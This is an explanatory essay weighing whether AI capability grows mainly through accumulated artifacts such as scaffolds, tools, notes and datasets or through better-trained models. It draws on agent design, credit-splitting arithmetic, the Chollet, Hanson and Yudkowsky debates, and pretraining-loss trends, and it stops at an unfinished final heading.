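# Does AI capability grow through accumulated artifacts or through better models?

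## What counts as an artifact and what counts as a better model

Researchers who study cultural evolution, or how knowledge and technology pass between people and change over time, hold that humans became capable mainly by accumulating tools, techniques and records, while individual brains changed little. They call the result cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technology that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. It depends on a ratchet effect, in which people keep past improvements and build on them. Some of these researchers also use the term collective brain for the idea that innovation comes more from a connected population exchanging ideas than from gifted individuals.

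AI systems may be improving because useful code, datasets, tools and written instructions are accumulating around them, or because the neural networks at their centre are getting better.

A model is a trained neural network, defined by its weights and considered without the software around it. The weights are the numbers learned during training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes each weight as the strength of one connection between two of the network's processing units. An artifact is anything useful and reusable that is stored outside a model's weights. This definition excludes files of weights, even though they are also stored and reusable, because the dispute is over what the weights contribute compared with everything else.

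There are three competing views of how AI capability grows. On the artifact view, it grows mainly because artifacts accumulate, much as they did in human history. On the model view, it grows mainly because developers train better models, and artifacts help only as far as a model can use them. On the feedback view, artifacts and models improve each other, because better models produce better code and data, which developers use to train the next model.

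### One agent, one task

Coding agents are a good example of the boundary because their makers document how they work. Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. (Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as intended.) Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six steps that might follow: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them, and run the tests again. The model only takes in and produces text, so at each step it outputs a request, such as a command to run, and ordinary software carries it out.

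*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's agent, Codex, works. Codex first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. The prompt contains standing instructions, a definition of each available tool, a description of what the agent has permission to do, any instructions the user keeps on file, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, Codex runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop repeats until the model's output contains no tool calls. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls for one request, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Codex therefore replaces the text with a shorter version when it grows past a threshold.

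This loop doesn't change the model's weights, so what an agent learns about a project carries over to later sessions only if it is saved in a file. Claude Code starts each new session without the earlier conversation and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a memory file, whichever limit comes first.

In the test-fixing task, the weights supply the ability to interpret an error message, pick out from many files the one that probably caused it, and write a correction. Almost everything else comes from several kinds of artifacts.

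| Artifact | What it is | In the test-fixing task |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions; many sources say "harness" | Claude Code or Codex, including the loop |
| Tool | A program that the model can call through the scaffold | The command line, the file editor |
| Instruction file | Text that people or agents write for agents to load | Project conventions; a "skill", which is a stored procedure for one type of job |
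| Memory | Notes that an agent saves from earlier work | A note on how to run this project's tests |
| Codebase | Existing programs and the libraries they rely on | The source files and the tests themselves |
| Dataset | A stored collection of examples for training or testing models | None directly, though training drew on many |
| Proofs and records | Checked results and histories that later work can build on | The log of past changes to the code |

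The tests let the agent find out whether its correction worked. Without such a check, according to Anthropic's glossary, only the agent determines when the work is finished. The same agent can therefore perform better in a project with good tests than in one without them.

Some of these parts are easier to separate from the model than others. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) divides an agent into six components: the model, its memory, the construction of its context, the choice of tools and helper agents, the control loop, and a layer that verifies and restricts actions. Gu considers memory and verification the easiest to isolate because they leave records that exist apart from any one step of the model. The model and the construction of its context are the hardest, since a stronger model can make up for a messier prompt and vice versa. Codex, for example, comes with standing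 instructions written for particular models, so switching the model also changes part of the scaffold.

### Datasets, training code and run-time computation

A dataset is an artifact, but it adds to capability through the weights of the model trained on it. Suppose a developer filters web text more carefully and trains a better model on the result. Two people who agree on these facts can still give opposite answers about what caused the gain, one crediting the dataset it came from and the other crediting the model that now has it.

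The same thing happens with techniques. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) lists "chain of thought", in which the user's prompt encourages the model to work through a problem step by step, among the ways to improve a finished model. Developers have since trained models to produce such steps themselves, as Bengio and colleagues describe. This is absorption, in which something first done outside the model is later trained into its weights. A gain that once came from a written instruction then counts as part of the model. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also uses an artifact, because the stored outputs are a dataset. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on datasets of as few as 1,000 examples from stronger systems.

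Training code, which includes the programs that run training and the libraries they use, is an artifact that produces models. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point to libraries and compilers that use the same chips more efficiently. They also note that researchers who re-create an old method usually run it on current libraries, which makes the method look better than it was and hides part of the libraries' contribution to progress.

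Computation used at run time is neither an artifact nor a better model. Claude Code has an "effort level" setting that makes the same model produce more or less reasoning text before it acts, with no change to the weights or the scaffold. In one method that Davidson and colleagues survey, a second program rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the best, at about 200 times the original cost per answer. If a comparison of two scaffolds ignores such costs, it may be measuring the effect of extra computation instead of the difference between the scaffolds. Run-time computation leaves an artifact if someone keeps the result, such as a proof, a working program or a note for next time.

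### Why no single split of the gain is forced

Dividing credit between a model and a scaffold is not straightforward, even when the two can be cleanly separated. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts a set of tasks with either an old or a new model and either an old or a new scaffold.

| Invented scores | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 45% |
| New model | 60% | 85% |

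Replacing both the model and the scaffold raises the score by 55 points, but how much each contributes depends on which is replaced first. Replacing the model first adds 30 points, and the new scaffold then adds 25. Replacing the scaffold first adds 15, and the new model then adds 40.

The separate gains of 30 and 15 points would bring the score to 75% if they added up, but the two improvements together reach 85%. The extra 10 points are the interaction. They appear only when both improvements are present, so the table gives no basis for assigning them to one or the other.

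A common solution is to average over the possible orders. The model then gets 35 points, halfway between 30 and 40, and the scaffold gets 20, halfway between 15 and 25. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Erdil and Besiroglu used it to divide progress in image recognition among three factors, which means averaging over six orders. Its advantages are that the shares add up to the total and the order of the changes stops mattering. But here it splits the interaction equally between the model and the scaffold, which is a convention about fairness and doesn't show what caused the gain.

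An averaged split can mislead badly, as a real experiment of the same design shows. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested old and new programs for a standard type of logic puzzle on computers from 1999 and 2019. The 1996 program Grasp solved 73 of 200 puzzles on the old computer and 76 on the new one. The 2019 program MapleSat19 solved 77 on the old computer and 195 on the new one. The newer computer alone added three solved puzzles, the newer program alone added four, and the two together added 122. The averaged split gives each change roughly half the credit, which is arithmetically correct but hides the fact that neither achieved much without the other.

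AI agents show interactions too. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports scores on a test of whether agents can reproduce published scientific results. Changing the scaffold raised one model's score from 33% to 47% and a newer model's from 42% to 78%, so the newer model gained 22 points more. However, the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists only one run for each score.

### Compute, algorithms and data

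Most research on the sources of AI progress instead divides them into three training inputs: compute (the amount of calculation), algorithms (the methods, including the design of the network), and data (the examples). Researchers compare these inputs by converting improvements into compute. An improvement's compute efficiency gain is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same capability.

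Davidson and colleagues estimate an equivalent quantity for techniques applied after training. They measure the score of a model trained with a given amount of compute, then its higher score with the technique added. They estimate how much compute a model without the technique would need to reach that higher score, and divide this by the original amount. If the plain model would need five times as much, the gain is 5. Multiplying the gain by the compute actually used gives "effective compute", so ten times more compute and a fivefold gain together count as a fiftyfold increase.

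In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of skill at predicting text halved about every eight months. Averaging over orders as above, they attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to algorithms.

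These figures do not settle the dispute between the artifact view and the model view. Algorithms and data enter a training run as code and datasets, which are artifacts, and then become part of the model. Ho and colleagues also could not separate better data from better use of the same data, and their estimate counts both as "algorithms". The study left out techniques applied after the initial training, including scaffolds, so the standard division describes how models improved but only part of how agents improved.

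The standard division of AI progress into compute and algorithms is also complicated by interactions between the two. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the extrapolated efficiency gains, measured in logarithms, to two changes: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both bring larger gains at larger scale. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, the modern transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold in small training runs and 26-fold in runs about 30 times larger. The experiments were tiny by current standards, and the 88% figure depends on extending their trends by about five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, much of the progress usually attributed to algorithms would not have appeared without more compute.

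### Three readings of the thesis

The claim that artifacts drive AI capability can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

If the question is treated as one of accounting, it is about the share of measured gains that comes from artifacts. Performance at one date and growth over time then need separate answers. A coding agent would score zero without an operating system, but an operating system that stayed the same from one year to the next explains none of the improvement between those years. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared agents on a public leaderboard and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. They add that their data cannot show how scaffolds have improved over time, so the finding helps explain differences between agents but doesn't establish how much scaffolds contribute to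 growth.

If the question is about bottlenecks, it concerns which input would stall progress if frozen. In the invented example, an agent with a frozen model (one whose weights stay fixed while its tools, notes or scaffold change) stops at 45% and misses 40 of the 55 points gained when both inputs improve. An agent with a frozen scaffold stops at 60% and misses 25. These losses add up to 65 points, more than the whole gain, because both include the points that come only from improving the two inputs together. The losses therefore don't measure each input's share of the gain, and both inputs can be indispensable.

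Read as a forecast, the question is which input will dominate from now on. Gu claims that once models are capable enough, further progress in agents will depend as much on the design of the surrounding system as on stronger models. Gundlach and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that future models will build whatever tools they need on the spot and make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary, but they think it more likely that scaffolds will stay important or become more so. The past contributions of artifacts and models are weak evidence either way, because models can absorb a technique that began as an artifact within a few years.

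The bottleneck reading matters most for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how fast takeoff would be, and much of the disagreement concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate AI progress by improving AI software while hardware stays fixed. How plausible this is depends on how far the other inputs can advance AI without more hardware.

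## The case that accumulated artifacts drive AI capability

Much of the artifact view began as a reply to the forecast of an intelligence explosion. Ramez Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014) takes this forecast from a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, who predicted that the first machine smarter than a human would design a still smarter one in less time than people had needed to build the first, and that each later step would be faster again. Critics replied that people have always used their best tools to make better tools, and that progress comes more from the whole stock of tools and knowledge than from any single mind.

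The strongest version of the argument combines the words of several authors.

1. Human intelligence lies mostly outside the individual brain. François Chollet, who created the Keras library for building neural networks, wrote in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that it is "largely externalized, contained not in our brain but in our civilization".
2. People make new tools with the whole existing set of tools. Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, describes "an enormous conglomerate of tools" that grows with each addition.
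3. A system that thinks well does so mostly because of what it knows. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), expected the abilities of future superintelligences to "come mainly from vast mental content and computational resources".
4. Today's AI already depends on such a stock. According to Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, modern AI "rests atop libraries, the Web, tens of thousands of human coders", as well as users around the world.
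5. Future gains will depend on it too. Gu expects progress in agents to depend "as much on system design as on stronger foundation models".

Conclusion: AI capability grows mainly because artifacts accumulate, and the arrival of what Chollet calls "better brains" "will not qualitatively affect" the process.

No single author defends this whole argument, and its conclusion is stronger than some of its premises. Gu writes "as much," which still gives models half the credit, and Hanson refers to "computational resources," which are not artifacts.

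### Brains, tools and bottlenecks

Chollet's evidence comes from people. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read, leaving most of the child's potential unused. A modern scientist relies on computers, colleagues, notes and mathematical notation to solve much of a problem. Chollet suggests that the scientist's own thinking may matter no more to the whole process than one transistor matters to a chip. He concludes that the environment limits what people achieve, and that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes most of the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), arguing in part that human brains differ too little to show what a much better one could do.

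That objection is valid. Over those 10,000 years, tools changed enormously and brains hardly at all, so changes in brains could not have explained much of the growth. The historical record shows what people gained from better tools with nearly the same brains, but not what they would have gained from better brains with the same tools. In AI, both models and artifacts change within months, and we can infer little about the gain from improving one by measuring the gain from improving the other.

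Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, accepts that circumstances explain most of what a typical person can do, but thinks individuals are the bottleneck at the frontier, where someone has to make the next discovery. Crivello points out that AI companies were offering seven-figure pay because they could not find enough talented researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that human intelligence never limited AI design.

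Naam's main example is the chipmaker Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors and write better design software. The new processors then run the new software, which helps design the next generation. Intel is therefore already more capable than any individual, and it works on improving its own design tools. Yet the doubling time in Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip progress, stayed roughly constant.

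The example supports the claim that such a loop need not lead to runaway growth. But a constant doubling time is exponential growth, which counts against Chollet's further claim that self-improving systems make roughly linear progress. The loop also mixes artifacts, such as design software, with faster chips, which add compute. And the engineers' brains didn't improve, so Intel's history can't show what happens when the designers improve as well.

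Naam adds a calculation. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 41% more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. The successor could manage a further 19%, the square root of 1.41 being about 1.19. Each factor is the square root of the one before, so together they multiply to

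2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2,

and the process levels off after one more doubling. If difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence, every step would be another doubling and the process would never level off. Naam borrows the square from approximate methods for simulating molecules and gives no measurement for AI design. The calculation also contains no tools. It is an argument for slow self-improvement, which could be true even if artifacts contributed little.

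Vinding generalises from Naam's example. Computer programs already make calculations that no person could, and engineers in almost every field depend on them. Human ingenuity is one component of this system, so Vinding doubts that a shortage of software engineers is the main limit on building more capable machines. Vinding expects that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware production and energy would soon become the limits. This is a reason to think that better designers alone would not be enough, but not a reason to credit the tools over the designers, because the two depend on each other and neither achieves much alone.

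### Content against architecture

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, by discovering powerful insights into architecture, meaning the general design of a thinking system. Hanson thought such insights were rare and that content, the mass of specific knowledge a system holds, mattered much more.

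Hanson found support in the work of Douglas Lenat, who built a self-improving program called Eurisko. Lenat concluded from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and learn for itself. In a 1993 text that Hanson quotes, Guha and Lenat call Cyc's implementation "just scaffolding to facilitate the accretion of that Content".

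In later posts, Hanson argues from the history of innovation that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that architectures that look new usually rearrange old ones. A 2014 post on Overcoming Bias describes intelligence as the combined work of many good modules, each useful for some mental tasks. A system that performed well across a wide range of tasks would probably need thousands of them, more than one small project could invent. Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky*, first written in 1999, applies the same reasoning to whole economies. Advances in one place depend on advances everywhere else, so an isolated group is unlikely to overtake the rest.

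In 2008, Hanson expected that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge, and systems able to use Cyc would arrive "well before AIs that can parse and use random human writings". Neither happened. Large language models learned from ordinary text, and hand-coded knowledge like Cyc's played no significant part in their rise.

Hanson's broader claim about content did better. In the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom: Whose Predictions Were Better?*, one commenter gives Hanson the point because the most useful machine-learning systems of the time, except game-playing programs, relied heavily on imitating human experts. But training absorbs text into a model's weights, whereas Cyc would have remained a database outside the system that used it. Hanson's point therefore supports the artifact view only if the text deserves more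 credit than the training that used it.

Hanson's record on architecture is weaker. He wrote in the 2014 post that in nine years of AI research he never saw one reasonable architecture make a huge difference compared with another. The transformer is a strong counterexample, since its advantage over the LSTM is large and growing. Hanson also attributes most AI successes, and most software innovation, to cheaper hardware. If he is right, sudden leaps by one clever project are less likely, but compute rivals artifacts as the main source of growth.

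### Large models as stores of culture

Farrell and colleagues attribute most of large models' success to the text they are trained on, and write that the algorithms "are not really the key to the models' success". They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number, which a buyer can act on without knowing those facts. A large model condenses an enormous body of text, losing some of the detail, and can then rearrange it on request. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the work of thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers.

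Accumulated artifacts explain where a model's knowledge comes from better than they explain why capability grows. Farrell and colleagues date the digitization of nearly all text, pictures and film to around 2000, roughly two decades before large language models became widely useful. Because this material was available throughout that period, its existence can't explain when capability grew, although training on larger or better-chosen selections from it might.

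Farrell and colleagues also limit their claim to the large models of early 2025, which they consider no more like agents than a library catalogue is, and they allow that future systems might be different. Coding agents already fit the comparison poorly, because they act on the results of their own tests. Farrell and colleagues also don't think stored culture is enough by itself, because cultural technologies depend on individuals who can form new ideas: "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation".

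A year later, one of the four, James Evans, made a bolder forecast with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay for *Science*. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social. Primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could run a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy. They describe language models as "the cultural ratchet made computationally active" and expect more powerful AI to come in the same way as the earlier leaps, from "composing richer social systems" of people and agents.

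Their evidence from AI is a study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. While working through a problem, these models produce text that resembles a debate between different perspectives, with questions and corrections. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. The pattern also became more common when training rewarded models only for correct answers.

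This is better evidence for the value of debate than of artifacts. Training put the habit into the weights, so the gain belongs to the model, and the debate leaves no artifact unless someone saves it. The forecast about societies of agents is also closer to the collective brain view than to the artifact view, because many agents could exchange ideas without building up anything lasting.

Petter Holme offers a friendly criticism of the essay in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. Holme argues that groups also produce collective stupidity, and takes the falling returns to academic research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't simply grow with group size. Collective intelligence and collective stupidity might now be in balance, in which case agents that learned from human knowledge would get stuck at about the human level. Holme doesn't claim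 to know whether this is true, and advises against relying on analogies with human society at all, since commercial pressure could soon make systems of agents quite different from human societies. The same advice applies to Chollet's and Naam's arguments.

### The system around the model

Gu relies less on analogy and more on how current agents work. The paper gives no formula for how an agent's six components determine its performance, and it reports no new experiment. Its main evidence is that other researchers raised scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, by redesigning the interface between the agent and the computer while keeping the same model. Both Gu and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) conclude from this result that the score can't be attributed to the model's weights alone, since it changes with the interface.

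Gu also cites an Anthropic system in which a lead agent delegates to several helpers. It beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation. In a related analysis, however, the amount of text the agents processed accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra computation that a better scaffold allows, rather than from the scaffold itself.

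One objection is that stronger models will learn to manage their own memory, context and tools. Gu replies that an agent acting on private files or outside services will still need explicit controls over what it may do, and records that let people trace its mistakes. This is a good reason to expect scaffolds to survive, but a permission system can be necessary without explaining any growth in capability.

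Accumulation can also do harm. Gu gives the example of a saved note that records which file contains a piece of code. After programmers reorganise the project, the note is wrong, but a search still ranks it highly because its wording hasn't changed, so the agent acts on it with confidence. More notes help only if something checks them against the current state of the project. Most benchmarks can't detect either the benefit or the harm, because they reset the agent between tasks. So the evidence that scaffolds matter today is much stronger than the evidence that agents improve as their stored artifacts accumulate.

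### Claims about AI and claims about humans

The authors differ in how much they say about AI's past, AI's future and humans.

| Source | AI so far | AI's future | Humans and their organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Brains never limited AI design much | Progress stays roughly linear | Intelligence is mostly external |
| Naam | No explanation of its growth | Self-improvement need not run away | Companies already improve their own tools |
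| Vinding | No separate explanation | Other limits replace the shortage of engineers | The whole set of tools produces new tools |
| Hanson | Cheaper hardware and many small contributions | Content and compute matter most | Culture gave humans their advantage |
| Farrell and colleagues | Human text and labour explain large models' success | Agent-like AI remains possible | Culture and institutions organise knowledge |
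| Evans and colleagues | Reasoning models simulate debate | Societies of people and agents drive growth | Earlier leaps were social |
| Gu | Scaffolds affect present performance | System design matters as much as models | No claim |

Chollet, Naam, Vinding, and Evans and colleagues forecast AI's progress mostly from human history and organisations, so their forecasts are only as reliable as that comparison. Hanson gives the fullest explanation of AI's past growth, and his is the one that attributes a large share of it to hardware.

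### What would count against the view

The artifact view is testable only if it predicts what happens when one input changes and another stays fixed. If a defender credited every better model to the datasets and code behind it, no observation would count against the view.

Gu's forecast would be doubtful if scaffolds mattered less with each generation of models. Researchers could test this by running each new model twice, once with only a command line and a simple loop, and once with the best scaffold and all the tools and notes that people and agents have stored for it. If scores kept rising while the gap between the two setups closed, artifacts outside the model would be losing importance. It would also count against the forecast if a frozen model soon stopped improving however many tools and notes it accumulated, since that would show that accumulation alone can't sustain growth.

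To test the claim about content, developers would instead need to train a model with current methods and plenty of compute, but only on text written before, say, 2015. If that model came close to current models in general ability, the growth of datasets since then could not have contributed much. Hanson's argument would also be weaker if a project with no access to other groups' new code and data pulled far ahead of groups that shared theirs.

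The artifact view clearly fails for the board game Go. People had built up a large body of knowledge about the game, but the program AlphaGo Zero used none of their recorded games. According to MIRI's reply to Chollet, it surpassed human play after three days of playing against itself. However, Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so a program can generate and score its own practice in a way that few other subjects allow.

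## The case that better models drive AI capability

AlphaGo Zero is also a central example for the model view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that nobody could reinvent Go strategy alone and then beat the best professionals. People need old games to study and strong opponents to learn from. AlphaGo Zero needed neither, and Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why an AI couldn't surpass people at scientific reasoning in the same way.

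### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Chollet argued that the cleverest people don't achieve proportionally more than everyone else, and that a superhuman mind living in our society wouldn't either. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky argues that the same reasoning would imply that no human could walk on the Moon, because the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

An artifact's value depends on the mind using it. Chimpanzees given a university's laboratories and books, for example, still wouldn't do science. This thought experiment extends Yudkowsky's argument but isn't in his essay.

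Yudkowsky also explains why human geniuses are a poor guide to what better minds could do. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population carried each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex mental machinery therefore has to be common to the whole species, and Einstein's brain was a variation on the usual design. AI models differ from each other much more than people do, because developers can change a model's size, design and training between releases. In that respect, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a better comparison for AI than the gap between ordinary people and geniuses.

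Chollet cites children who grew up without human contact and never developed normal intelligence as evidence that environment is important. Yudkowsky compares this to vision. The brain's visual areas also fail to develop properly without light, but nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the light. There was no selection pressure for brains to develop without something the environment always supplied. The children's cases show that culture is necessary for human intelligence, but not how much culture contributes to it.

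Another of Chollet's arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains patterns, and some methods find them in many more situations than others. Take a coin with an unknown bias. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well for only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead estimates the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, as

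(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads at 5/6. If the true chance is 73%, the estimate gets close to it within a couple of hundred flips, and the same rule works for a coin with any other bias. A fixed rule that always predicts 73% is like stored knowledge, which a general learner soon makes unnecessary. Coin flips are quick, though, and stored results stay useful for much longer when each observation takes a year of laboratory work.

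In response to Chollet's claim that brains were never a bottleneck in AI design, Yudkowsky imagines running AI researchers' brains 1,000 times faster while they still have access to computers. He guesses that progress would speed up about 50-fold, whereas processors 1,000 times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. Neither number comes from a measurement, and the guess about processors looks especially doubtful now, given how much of AI's progress since 2017 has depended on larger training runs.

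Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for performance at a given time than for growth over time, because human technology has grown enormously while human brains have barely changed.

### Different models with the same tools

Researchers can run a version of the chimpanzee comparison on AI. Weak and strong models can use the same internet, code libraries and compilers (programs that turn code into instructions for a computer). If two models have equal access to these tools, work in the same scaffold and have the same limit on computation, any difference in their scores must come from the models.

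In the CORE-Bench runs, for example, the newer model beat the older one in both scaffolds, and a difference in tools can't explain either gap. But the gap was much wider in the better scaffold, so researchers can't assume that a model's advantage in one scaffold will be the same size in another.

A test with hardly any tools shows more clearly whether the models themselves are improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* includes an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Scores on this index rose linearly, so models kept improving without better tools. Other measures began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared, but this one didn't. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may have focused on other kinds of work. If so, part of the acceleration elsewhere came from models learning to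 use resources that WeirdML doesn't provide.

The timing of progress at different companies also points towards training. The blogger nostalgebraist compares trends on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for solving practice problems. Both companies had access to public libraries and websites throughout, so these can't easily explain jumps about a year apart, though private training data and practice problems still could.

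The main limit of the shared-stock argument is that it locates the difference in capability between models in their weights but doesn't explain what made some weights better. It also holds the stock of artifacts fixed, so it can't show how much capability every model gains as that stock grows.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a historical case for general learning methods in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Throughout 70 years of AI research, Sutton wrote, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into programs. This helped for a while and then stopped helping, and eventually a more general method did better by using much more computation. Sutton thought that search, which examines many possibilities, and learning were the two kinds of method that could keep improving with more computation.

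The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once designed programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but later networks learned most of what to look for from images. Sutton argued that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to design for the amount they have at the time.

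The prediction has held up very well for knowledge inside the model, where learning from text succeeded and hand-coded projects such as Cyc did not. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a similar account of current AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He accepts that developers use a variety of methods, but thinks these are mostly "harnessing the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

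The record outside the model is mixed. Scaffolds, which are built by hand, still raise scores in 2026. Training has since moved some of their functions into the weights, as Sutton would expect, but permission systems and tests of an agent's work have remained outside. People also still make many choices about which data to train on. Sutton also has doubts about language models because they depend so heavily on human knowledge. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that systems learning from their own experience might overtake language models.

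"The Bitter Lesson" is also mainly about computation. It supports the case for better models when the computation goes into training, but Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, used much of its computation during play, which made it stronger without any learning.

### What pretraining loss measures

Comparing models on tasks usually involves a scaffold, even if it is only a simple loop, but pretraining loss can be measured without one. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how poorly the resulting "base model" predicts text it hasn't seen.

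Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 25%, the loss for that token is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. At 50% the loss is about 0.69. Averaging over all n tokens in a text gives

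loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Another name for this number is log-perplexity.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because a computer can store likely tokens in fewer bits. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) finds that language models' benchmark scores rise nearly linearly with how well they compress text.

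OpenAI tested its base models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the results. The table's second column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token.

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
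| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

These small differences can matter because a program contains many thousands of tokens, and the last few points may depend on understanding what the code is for. But the loss doesn't show which abilities will appear at which level. OpenAI matched its past loss values to abilities only after seeing what the models could do.

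*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The analysis was done for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. At these rates, five months of progress in 2026 equalled three years before it. The size of the change depends on the fitting method, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's full range as roughly four to ten times. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and the two companies used different test data.

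The test gives the models no tools, notes or scaffold, so the result is strong evidence that the models themselves improved, though it doesn't show why. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

One explanation is a backlog of research. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all that research at once and then used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another is shown to be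 better.

The measurement is also open to doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the test set was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide improvement between GPT-4 and its successors. Another concern is that newer models train on more code, which would help them on this test in particular.

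### What loss misses

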